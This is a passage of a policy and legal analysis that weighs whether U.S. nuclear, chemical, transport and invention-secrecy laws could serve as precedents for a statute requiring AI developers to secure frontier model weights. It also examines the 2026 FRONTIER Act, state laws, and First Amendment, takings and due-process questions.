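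The Chemical-terrorism Vulnerability Information program continues because the government still has the documents it collected, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *OMB Approves CISA’s Chemical-terrorism Vulnerability Information ICR* (2025). When CISA renewed the paperwork for approving people to see those documents, it proposed to rely on a different statute from the one that had lapsed. The Department of Homeland Security's *Chemical-terrorism Vulnerability Information Training & Authorized User Application* says the replacement statute lets the agency safeguard information and limit its use to official duties. Such a law can support controls on an agency's copy of a document, but it gives the agency no power over a plant's original.

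In August 2026 the *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards* in the Code of Federal Regulations still set out the plants' duties, so a company that read only the regulation might mistakenly think those duties still applied.

In September 2026, GAO's *Chemical Security* reported that since the lapse, high-risk plants have had to identify and manage their own risks. CISA's staff for the chemical sector fell from 214 to 52 between fiscal years 2024 and 2025, though the lapse may not be the only cause. CISA officials and selected companies told GAO that the most significant challenge was losing access to checks of staff against the government's terrorist watchlist, which private companies can't do themselves. AI labs have a similar problem with foreign spies, because they can investigate an applicant's work history but can't search intelligence files. If a law on weights included government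 vetting and then expired, labs that relied on the vetting could be less secure than they expected.

### Controls on technical designs

Nuclear law also restricts some unclassified technical information, which is more like model weights than a guard rota is. The U.S. Code's *Dissemination of unclassified information* lets the Secretary of Energy prohibit the unauthorised spread of declassified weapon designs and of unclassified information about the design of certain nuclear facilities. The Secretary must first find that spreading the information would significantly raise the likelihood of illegal weapons production, or of theft or sabotage at nuclear sites.

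In making that judgement, the Secretary may consider how likely the harm would be if the information were never available. A similar test for weights would compare what an attacker could do with a stolen model to what they could already do with models that anyone can download. The result would change whenever a developer published a stronger open model.

The provision is a weaker precedent for private companies, because it concerns "atomic energy defense programs", which the government runs. The Invention Secrecy Act and the law on Restricted Data are closer precedents for technology that a company develops on its own.

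### Restricted Data: secret from the start

The Atomic Energy Act defines Restricted Data as all data about three subjects: the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons; the production of special nuclear material, mainly plutonium and enriched uranium; and the use of that material to produce energy. The only exception is data that officials have declassified or removed from the category. The definition doesn't mention who produced or holds the data.

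People often call such information "born secret" because it is classified as soon as it exists, without anyone deciding to classify it. It is therefore not CUI. It stays classified until officials release it, and 42 U.S.C. § 2162 requires them to continuously review the category and remove data that can be published "without undue risk". Under the CUI program, by contrast, officials who doubt whether information should be controlled are supposed to leave it uncontrolled.

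The Energy Department holds that Restricted Data can include private work. In 2001 it applied the category to parts of SILEX, a method of enriching uranium with lasers that an Australian company had developed. Such cases are rare. The courts have never settled whether the government may treat a private person's independent ideas as secret from the moment of their creation.

A "born secret" rule would have the advantage of controlling weights from the moment they are created. A model can become dangerous partway through training, before its developer has tested it or shown it to an official. If control depended on an official's decision, the lab would have no duty to protect the weights until that decision was made.

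But the rule works for nuclear weapons because almost nobody has a civilian use for a bomb design. The rule works less well for nuclear power, and the same act made it national policy to encourage the spread of scientific and technical information about atomic energy. Frontier models have much more civilian use. The same weights that could help someone attack a power grid also help a bank's programmers fix their software, and a lab couldn't serve the bank if every engineer who kept the model running needed a clearance.

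In rare cases, this law might already matter to a lab. If a general model produced a workable weapon design, that design would probably be Restricted Data, even if the model had worked it out from public physics. It is harder to say whether the weights would also be Restricted Data. The question is similar to whether a model trained on CUI contains that CUI, except that here nobody put the secret into the training data.

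### Silencing an inventor, and paying for it

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 (35 USC 181–188) lets the government stop private inventors from disclosing inventions that it didn't fund and doesn't own. It works through the patent system:

1. An inventor applies for a patent.
2. If disclosure might harm national security, the Patent Office shows the application to defense agencies.
3. If an agency concludes that disclosure would be harmful, the office orders the inventor to keep the invention secret and withholds the patent.
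4. The order lasts up to a year in peacetime, and the office can renew it each year if the agency finds that the national interest still requires secrecy.

The inventor can appeal to the Secretary of Commerce. Someone who knows of an order and wilfully discloses the invention faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to two years in prison, or both, and the inventor can lose the right to a patent. The CUI Registry has a category for secrecy orders, which covers the government's records of them.

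About 6,000 such orders were in effect in the early 2020s, according to Patent Office figures collected by the Federation of American Scientists. Most were renewals of older orders, and many covered government-funded inventions. But each year some new orders fall on private inventors without government support. The Federation calls these "John Doe" orders.

The act provides for compensation, which the three laws on security details do not. An inventor whose application would otherwise have led to a patent can claim compensation for the damage the order caused and for any use the government makes of the invention. If the agency and the inventor can't agree on an amount, the inventor can sue. Few inventors appear to have received much, partly because secrecy makes it hard to prove what an invention would have earned.

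The act would rarely apply to weights themselves, because secrecy orders depend on a patent application. A lab might apply to patent a training method, but it has no reason to include its weights in the application and can keep them as a trade secret instead. A file of numbers probably doesn't qualify for a patent anyway.

The 1951 act's idea of compensation is more useful. A duty not to disclose weights would have little effect on a lab that sells access to a closed model, since it already keeps them secret. The same duty could destroy the business plan of a developer that meant to publish its weights and earn money from support or hosting. If Congress ever barred such a release, the act would be a precedent for paying the developer.

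### What carries over to model weights

The direct duty on private holders would be the easiest to apply to model weights, because it doesn't depend on paper documents or nuclear plants. A law could require anyone who holds the weights of a certain kind of model to protect them, including developers, cloud companies and buyers of stolen weights. The duties to report leaks and to limit access to people who need it would also carry over, and many labs presumably do something similar already.

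Deciding whom to cover would be harder. Nuclear sites need a federal licence, and TSA already approves security programs for airports and airlines, so officials know which organizations those rules cover. There is no general federal licence for developing AI. The chemical program is a better precedent because it applied to ordinary companies based on what they held. A law on weights could apply to any company with a model above some threshold. That threshold would be harder to apply than one for chemicals, because a plant can weigh its chlorine, while finding out what a model can do takes extensive testing. The government's own test for a covered frontier model is also classified.

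Storage rules are hard to apply to model weights. Few people need to read a nuclear plant's security plan, so keeping it on an isolated computer is only a small inconvenience, but a popular model runs on many machines that constantly receive requests from the public. Under the nuclear rule on networks, a lab would have to stop serving its customers or build a system in which the machines that hold the weights count as separate from those that receive public requests. That might be possible, but the Commission didn't write the rule with such a system in mind.

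Part 1520's rules on security equipment are a closer comparison. They protect performance specifications and test data for devices that detect weapons and explosives. A manufacturer can sell a baggage scanner without disclosing the figures that would show a terrorist what it misses. A lab could likewise sell a model's answers while protecting its weights.

Some weights may already be Sensitive Security Information. The category includes the results of transport security research that Homeland Security or the Transportation Department has funded, approved or accepted, if disclosure would be harmful. If a company used a TSA grant to train a model that finds weapons in X-ray images, an attacker with the weights could test ways of hiding a knife until one worked. The weights could well fall into the category, and the company would then have to protect them on its own servers under Part 1520,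 even if the grant had no CUI clause. This research category wouldn't cover a general-purpose model, which doesn't come from transport security research.

A leak of weights would also be harder to repair. If an airport's plan leaks, the airport can change its locks, move its guards and write a new plan, which makes the old one much less useful. A lab can only release a better model, and the stolen copy will keep working. The "reasonable steps" and locked cabinet that may be enough to protect a replaceable plan are too little for weights that a foreign intelligence service would spend years trying to steal.

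In this respect, weights are more like the uranium at a nuclear plant than the security plan that protects it. Under nuclear law, Safeguards Information rules keep the plan secret, while separate rules require fences, armed guards and exercises in which mock attackers try to get in. A lab's equivalent of the plan would be its network diagrams, staff access lists and security test results, which Congress could protect by copying the older laws almost word for word. The rules on guarding nuclear material are the better model for protecting the weights themselves.

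## What would a statute for model weights need, and would it survive in court?

Congress could require AI companies to protect the weights they want to keep secret, and courts would probably uphold the law if it covered only those weights. A law that stopped developers from publishing weights would be much harder to defend, because it might violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The drafters would also have to decide which models to cover, how much security to require, and how companies could challenge decisions.

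### Laws and bills that already cover weights

Three states have acted before Congress has. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including how they secure unreleased weights. New York's RAISE Act is similar. Illinois followed in July 2026 with its AI Safety Measures Act. Nee's *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights* describes the Illinois law as requiring safeguards against theft, tampering and unauthorised access. IAPP's *A view from DC* describes independent audits as the main feature that sets the law apart.

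In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a discussion draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). Its security duty is one line, "cybersecurity to secure nonpublic model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer", in a list of subjects that a large developer's risk framework must cover. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the draft would also have the Government Accountability Office audit how well weights are protected.

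The part of the draft on frontier models became a separate bill on 23 July, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which keeps the same line about weights. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Kelley's *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (2026) reports that Suhas Subramanyam, one of the bill's sponsors, pushed for the committee to take it up in September. No vote appears to have followed by December.

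| Text | Status in December 2026 | Who has the duty | What it requires for weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with revenue over $500 million | A published framework that covers the security of unreleased weights |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Similar to California |
| Illinois AI Safety Measures Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Safeguards against theft, tampering and unauthorised access |
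| FRONTIER Act | Pending in a House committee | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with revenue over $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion in three years | A framework that meets federal minimum requirements, with a yearly audit |
| Harrigan amendment | Apparently left out of the defense act | The Defense Department | Strategies to protect weights from foreign states |

Representative Pat Harrigan proposed the last of these in June 2026 as an addition to the annual defense act. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) would have required the Defense Department to define AI systems that would pose "a grave national security threat if acquired or stolen by adversaries" and develop an approach to limit their spread. As part of that work, the department would have reviewed how the Energy Department handles Restricted Data, the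 nuclear information that is classified from the moment it exists.

The amendment would not have bound any company, and it would have required only a review of the nuclear rules, not their adoption. It would also have required the department to assess the value of running its own secure project to build highly advanced AI. Weights from such a project would be the government's own work, so the problem of private weights would not arise.

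The House Armed Services Committee released the final text of the fiscal 2027 defense act on 8 December (Smith, *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA*, 2026). That text, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), has no such section in the subtitle where Harrigan meant to put it, so the proposal seems to have failed, at least in that form. A bipartisan Senate bill described in October would create reporting requirements for the department's large AI contractors, but its guidance would be voluntary (Vincent, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, 2026).

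### Which models to cover

A law can set its boundary by computing power, by tested capability, or by letting an official name particular models.

A threshold based on computing power is the easiest to apply. The FRONTIER Act covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting both the original training and the developer's later fine-tuning. A lab can calculate the total from its own records and can usually predict it before training starts.

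Computing power becomes a worse guide to danger as training methods improve. NTIA's *Recommendations*, part of a Commerce Department agency's 2024 report on open-weight models, makes the same point about model size, noting that Meta's Llama 3 8B did better on several tests than the much larger Llama 2 70B and that some biological design tools are tiny compared with a chatbot. The FRONTIER Act would let Commerce raise the computing threshold but not lower it. If someone found a way to train an equally dangerous model with a tenth of the computing, Congress would have to amend the law to cover it.

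The bill's financial thresholds leave another gap, because the duty to secure weights applies only to a developer that meets both the revenue and the spending thresholds in the table. A lab that raised $5 billion from investors and trained the best model in the world, but sold nothing, would have no duty to write a framework. The revenue test is meant to spare small firms, but a firm that can spend $1 billion on AI isn't small, and its weights are a target for spies whether or not it has customers. Dropping the revenue test would close the gap.

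The statute would also need to set when the duty begins. A model that has used 90% of its planned computing may still be under the threshold, but a thief with enough chips could finish the training. The law could start the duty when a lab begins a training run that it expects to exceed the threshold.

A capability test would come closer to measuring what people fear, but it would be slower and more open to dispute, since the result depends on how hard the testers try. Case-by-case designation is the most flexible option, but it leaves weights unprotected until an official acts, and it gives that official a lot of power over one company. It is probably best to combine approaches, requiring basic security from everyone above a computing threshold and stricter security once tests show a model is dangerous.

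### What counts as the weights

The June draft defines an AI model as "the set of parameter values or weights that define a particular mathematical function". Under a strict reading, changing the numbers creates a different model, so a lab that retrains its model every week would have a new one every week. The FRONTIER Act replaces this wording with an older legal definition of AI. It covers changes to a model under a separate term, "substantial modification", which Commerce would define further by regulation.

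Both texts define "model weight" in the singular, as a numerical parameter that training adjusts and that helps turn input into output in a frontier model. This is a good choice because the definition would cover a fragment of the file, and a thief might copy a large model one piece at a time.

The definition is less clear about compressed copies. Engineers often round a model's numbers so that it runs on cheaper hardware, and the rounded version may be nearly as capable. A lab could argue that rounding, not training, produced the rounded numbers. The drafters should state that a compressed copy counts.

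### How much security, and who decides

The FRONTIER Act requires a developer to write a framework that includes "information relating to how" it secures its weights, and to follow that framework. On those words alone, a lab could comply by promising weak security and then providing it.

The bill avoids this result by having a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security issue minimum requirements by regulation within 180 days, after public comment. Almost everything would depend on those requirements. The bill doesn't specify whether labs must be able to stop a careless employee, a criminal gang or a foreign intelligence service.

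Harrigan's amendment is better on this point because it refers to protecting weights from "highly resourced adversaries, including nation-states". Congress could put that phrase in a statute as the goal and let a regulator choose the measures, much as the lapsed chemical security program set outcomes for plants. The regulator could then update the measures as attackers improve. It could also phase them in, since a lab can't rebuild its data centres in 180 days.

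The yearly audit under the FRONTIER Act would help less than it seems to, because the auditor, who could have no financial ties to the developer, would check only whether the developer had followed its own framework. A team of government hackers trying to steal the weights would be a much better test of whether the framework works.

Commerce is a reasonable regulator because it makes rules in public and already deals with AI companies. But the National Security Agency (NSA) knows far more about how foreign spies break into networks. The statute could require Commerce to consult the NSA on the security measures but leave the final decision to an official whom Congress and the courts can question.

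### A duty on companies or a category of information

All three state laws and the FRONTIER Act put duties on developers. Congress could instead create a legal category for the weights themselves, as it did for nuclear and airport security plans. The choice matters most once the weights leave the developer.

A duty on developers is simpler because the regulator knows who they are, and they know which models they have trained. But the FRONTIER Act defines a developer as a company that has trained a frontier model or started to. That definition excludes a cloud company that only stores another firm's weights and someone who buys a stolen copy. The developer could bind the cloud company by contract, but it has no contract with the buyer.

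An information category would apply to the file no matter who held it. It would also set rules for how agencies handle their own copies, which would make those copies CUI Specified. But the law would be much broader. A category that covered "information about frontier model weights" could include academic papers, security complaints by employees and perhaps a journalist's notes. The rules would need exceptions, and somebody would have to decide who qualified for them.

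Congress can get most of the benefit of a CUI category without creating one that applies to everyone. The June draft, for example, exempts from public disclosure information that companies share with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department body that evaluates models. It also bars federal, state and local governments from using that information to regulate the company that shared it. Separately, it limits access to incident reports to staff with "a specific need to know". Provisions like these would let agencies treat their copies as CUI while leaving the company's original under the separate duty to secure it.

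A statute could include cloud companies by applying the same duty to anyone who knowingly stores a covered model for its developer. Criminal law is better suited to thieves and buyers of stolen weights, and could make it an offence to trade in weights that a person knows are stolen.

### Who may have access, and when control ends

A statute should distinguish between using a model and holding a copy of its weights. Customers could send prompts as they do now, but the law would limit how many employees could export the full weights.

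Vetting is the harder issue, because labs can't check applicants against intelligence files themselves. The FRONTIER Act does not appear to offer them such checks. A better law might let companies request government vetting for the few people who can copy the weights, and give rejected applicants a right to appeal. That would be more precise than a flat ban on foreign nationals.

Control should also end once anyone can download an equally capable model. A statute could do this by adapting the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule's exemption for models weaker than open ones. The FRONTIER Act offers a partial substitute by requiring Commerce to review the Act's thresholds at least every two years and allowing it to raise them.

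Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer could end the duty by publishing the weights, because the duty covers only "nonpublic" ones. If the release calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk, the bill treats it as a substantial modification, and the developer would have to publish a report on the model no later than the release. The developer would not ordinarily need permission to publish the weights.

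### Penalties and appeals

The FRONTIER Act's ordinary penalty is up to $1 million per violation per day, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. A single violation that lasted a year could cost $365 million, enough to matter even to a company that spends billions on chips. The penalty should depend on whether the lab met the standard, not on whether thieves succeeded, because a lab that expects a fine for a theft has a reason to hide it. Theft of weights is a "critical safety incident" that the developer must report.

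Section 8 of the bill creates a stronger power, letting the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use after finding that it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order lasts 45 days, while a final order lasts 90 days and needs a new finding for each renewal. The developer can demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary must justify the order, and can then challenge it in the federal courts in Washington. Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day, and a wilful breach would be a crime.

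Section 8 would also be the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model on those grounds. An export order like the one that took Anthropic's models offline in June 2026 might then be unlawful if its real purpose was to prevent a catastrophe. Commerce could reply that its purpose was to control exports, so the limit might be easy to avoid.

The bill would also override some state law. The section-by-section summary names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. But it describes the subjects states could not regulate as transparency, auditing and incident reporting, which do not include a plain duty to secure weights, so Illinois could argue that its safeguards survive. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) says the June draft could displace all three laws. If Congress means to replace the states' security duties, it should say so and make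 the federal duty at least as strong.

### Guarding a secret is not a speech restriction

A prior restraint is a government order that forbids speech before it happens. American courts presume that prior restraints are unconstitutional. In *New York Times Co. v. United States* (1971), the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, even though the government said publication would harm national security.

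A duty to guard private weights doesn't stop anyone from speaking if the owner wants to keep them secret. A lab that sells access to a closed model already tries to prevent its weights from being published. A rule that it must encrypt the file and log every copy regulates how it runs its computers, and the lab would struggle to name anything it wanted to express that the rule prevented.

Other parts of the same law could still raise speech problems. For example, a duty to publish a risk framework compels a company to speak. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report on how they moderate certain kinds of content. Developers might cite that case against the framework laws, though a description of computer security is less controversial than a company's views on hate speech. A law that required only security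 measures and confidential reports to a regulator would avoid most of this risk.

A ban on sharing leaked weights could also be challenged. In *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001), the Supreme Court protected a radio host who broadcast a phone call that someone else had illegally recorded, because the call concerned a public issue and the host had taken no part in the recording. A newspaper could rely on this ruling to print an internal memo about poor security at a lab, but the ruling is much less likely to protect someone who posts terabytes of stolen weights for others to run.

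### Can the government stop a developer from publishing?

The closest precedent for a ban is *United States v. Progressive* (1979). The Progressive, a political magazine, planned to print an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had used public sources, interviews and visits to nuclear facilities, and had no access to classified files. The government argued that the article contained Restricted Data anyway, and a federal trial judge in Wisconsin, Robert Warren, blocked publication. He treated the case differently from the Pentagon Papers partly because Congress had passed a law against disclosing this kind of information.

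So a statute would put the government in a stronger position than an executive order would. But *Progressive* is a weak precedent. The government dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper printed much of the same information, and no appeals court ever ruled on it. The case also concerned a bomb design, which has far fewer lawful uses than a model.

Two encryption cases support the opposite conclusion. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, wanted to post the source code of an encryption program, which export rules treated much like a weapon. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a panel of the Ninth Circuit held that the code was speech and that the licensing system was an unlawful prior restraint because it gave officials too much discretion and courts too little oversight. The full court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before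 the rehearing. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), brought by a law professor, the Sixth Circuit also held that the First Amendment protects source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It sent the case back for a lower court to weigh that protection against national security.

People can't read weights the way they read source code. Rozenshtein (2024) builds on this difference in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, arguing that weights work mainly as instructions for a machine. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, agree that the First Amendment probably protects algorithms but not weights. They nonetheless classify limits on releasing open models as a prior restraint, so a finding that weights aren't speech might not end the dispute. Mark (2025), announcing their work in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, calls it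 a starting point.

A contrary article in Lawfare, a site on national security law, argues that language models are "pure speech" because of how developers make them and what they contain. Laws that restrict them would then have to pass strict scrutiny, the hardest constitutional test, which requires a compelling reason and the narrowest possible rule. *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, also in Lawfare, takes a middle position. It argues that ChatGPT's answers are hard to describe as messages from one person to another, since ChatGPT can offer an opinion that everyone at OpenAI rejects, but it accepts that some laws about weights could still be unconstitutional.

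Rozenshtein's view seems stronger for simply uploading a model so that others can use it than for the work of researchers, who study weights to learn how models work and publish modified versions to prove a finding. A court might well decide that weights are partly expressive and partly functional, then apply intermediate scrutiny, which lets the government burden speech somewhat to serve an important interest unrelated to the ideas expressed. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court assumed that this standard applied and upheld the law against TikTok's Chinese ownership.

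Under that test, a court would give more weight to evidence of a model's danger than to its label. A ban on publishing every model trained with more than 10^26 operations would probably burden far too much harmless activity. The government would have a better chance of defending a ban on a single model if tests showed that the model could help an amateur build a biological weapon and that no available model could do the same.

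Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, is unsure whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing system for them should include First Amendment protections regardless. This is sensible, because if Congress left the protections out and a court later decided that weights were speech, the court could strike down the system just when officials needed it.

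*Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, lists the standard protections. The censor must decide quickly, must go to court to make a ban last, has the burden of proof there, and can restrain the film only briefly until a judge rules. Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would meet some of these conditions, since its orders expire and the Secretary has the burden at the hearing. But the developer, not the Secretary, must start the challenge, and a 90-day order could take effect before any judge had seen it.

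An emergency order under Section 8 could stop an open release because the bill's definition of "deploy" includes making a model available for copying. The rest of the bill does not restrict publication. Congress could reduce the risk by requiring the Secretary to seek a court's permission within a few days to continue any order that blocks publication.

### Trade secrets as property

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay when it takes private property for public use. *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984) applied this to trade secrets. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency test data in order to register pesticides, and a new law let the agency disclose some of that data and use it to assess competitors' products. The Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property, but the result depended on what the government had promised when Monsanto handed over the data:

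- Before October 1972, the pesticide law gave no clear guarantee of confidentiality, so Monsanto had no reasonable basis to expect one.
- From then until September 1978, the law did promise confidentiality for trade secrets, and breaking the promise could be a taking.
- After that, the law warned companies how the agency might use their data. A company that still applied had accepted the terms.

A duty to secure weights would not be a taking under this reasoning. The value of a trade secret lies in keeping others out, and the duty helps the owner do that. Complying would cost money, but that would not make the duty a taking, just as the cost of installing fire doors does not make a fire code one.

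A law that made labs hand over their weights for testing would need more care. A promise of confidentiality would initially lower the risk of a claim, but would strengthen the lab's claim if officials later broke it. Congress could rely on the third part of *Monsanto* and announce in advance what agencies may do with the weights. That might not be enough if labs had to submit their weights in order to sell the model at all. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), a case about raisins, the Supreme Court rejected the idea that permission to sell an ordinary product is a special benefit the government can trade for property. The government would have to argue that a frontier model is a dangerous product, like the pesticides in *Monsanto*, rather than an ordinary one like raisins.

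If a statute banned publication, the developer would still own the weights and could sell access to them, so a court would probably see the ban as a regulation and not a taking. A takings claim would be stronger if Congress banned the release of a model that a company had already trained for that purpose. Even then, courts usually award money, so a successful claim would not necessarily end the ban.

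### Secret thresholds and fair notice

Under Executive Order 14409, the threshold for a covered frontier model is classified. That is tolerable in a voluntary program, but in a law with fines it would raise a constitutional problem, because due process requires the government to tell people what the law demands before punishing them. In *General Electric Co. v. EPA* (1995), a federal appeals court threw out a fine because the company could not have known how the agency interpreted its own rule.

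Individual notice would solve part of the problem. If the NSA told a lab in writing that its model was covered and that stricter duties would begin in 60 days, the lab would know that it had to comply, and by when, even without seeing the test. The order does not require this notice, so a statute would have to.

The lab would also need a way to argue that the NSA was wrong. The leading case is *Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States* (2014). A Chinese-owned company had bought wind farm projects near a Navy site in Oregon, and President Obama ordered it to sell them. The appeals court in Washington held that, before losing its property, the company was entitled to notice, a chance to respond and the unclassified evidence, but not the classified evidence.

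A weights statute could follow *Ralls* and go a little further, for instance by letting a lawyer with a security clearance examine the classified test on the company's behalf. A threshold based on computing power avoids most of the problem because a lab can check the arithmetic itself. This is another reason to use a computing threshold for the basic duty and reserve classified tests for the strictest one.

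### The case for a statute

The argument for a law starts with labs' weak incentives to pay for security, since the public bears much of the harm from a theft and rivals may spend less. A duty shared by all labs would keep careful ones from falling behind and would cover those that never sign a federal contract.

A statute would also replace improvised orders. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the June 2026 order against Anthropic "entirely arbitrary". It accepted that a licensing regime might be necessary, but objected that the government had no formal testing process or agreed threshold and was using export law for a purpose it was not designed for. The government has shown that it will act against a model that worries it, and with a statute, companies would at least know the rules and could appeal to a judge.

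The cost would be modest for the companies concerned, because the FRONTIER Act would put its framework duty only on developers that spend at least $1 billion on AI over three years. The main weakness in the argument is that no theft of a leading model's weights is publicly known, though waiting for one would be risky.

### The case against

Opponents can reply that a law about stolen weights may not address how rivals catch up. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that the government, by its own account, recently used its strongest trade and sanctions tools in response to chip smuggling and fraudulent access to American models over the internet. Securing the weights would prevent neither. Labs might do more good by spending that money on detecting fake accounts.

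Many people also fear that a security duty would grow into a ban on open models. NTIA concluded in 2024 that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, and that a ban would make it harder for researchers and regulators to learn about the technology. Models have become much more capable since then, so the conclusion may need revisiting, but a ban would still hinder research because people need the weights to examine a model's internal workings. The Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024) adds that open models increase competition and are particularly useful to nonprofits like the institute.

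Companies with closed models have a commercial interest in how open weights are regulated. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, has argued that open-weight models are "inherently decelerationist" because they discourage investment in frontier models, a claim that Truth on the Market disputes. Techdirt's *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026) accuses Anthropic of opposing a ban while supporting limits that would remove what makes open models good. Whether or not that is fair, a regulator that relies on a few large labs for technical advice may adopt rules that suit those labs.

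A statute could affect smaller developers even if its thresholds are high. The FRONTIER Act counts the computing used for a model's original training as well as later fine-tuning. A startup that lightly adapts a published frontier model probably wouldn't become a frontier developer, since it didn't use that much computing itself, but it might have to pay a lawyer to confirm this. Cloud companies might also demand expensive security from every customer to avoid having to work out which models are covered.

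Most of these objections apply more to a broad law than to a narrow one. Congress could address the worry about open models by stating that nothing in the statute authorises an agency to restrict owners from publishing their weights. Some supporters of regulation would dislike that provision, because they may worry more about a dangerous open release than about theft. They could propose a separate law on publication, with its own evidence and safeguards, and a court could strike that law down without affecting the duty to keep secret weights secure.
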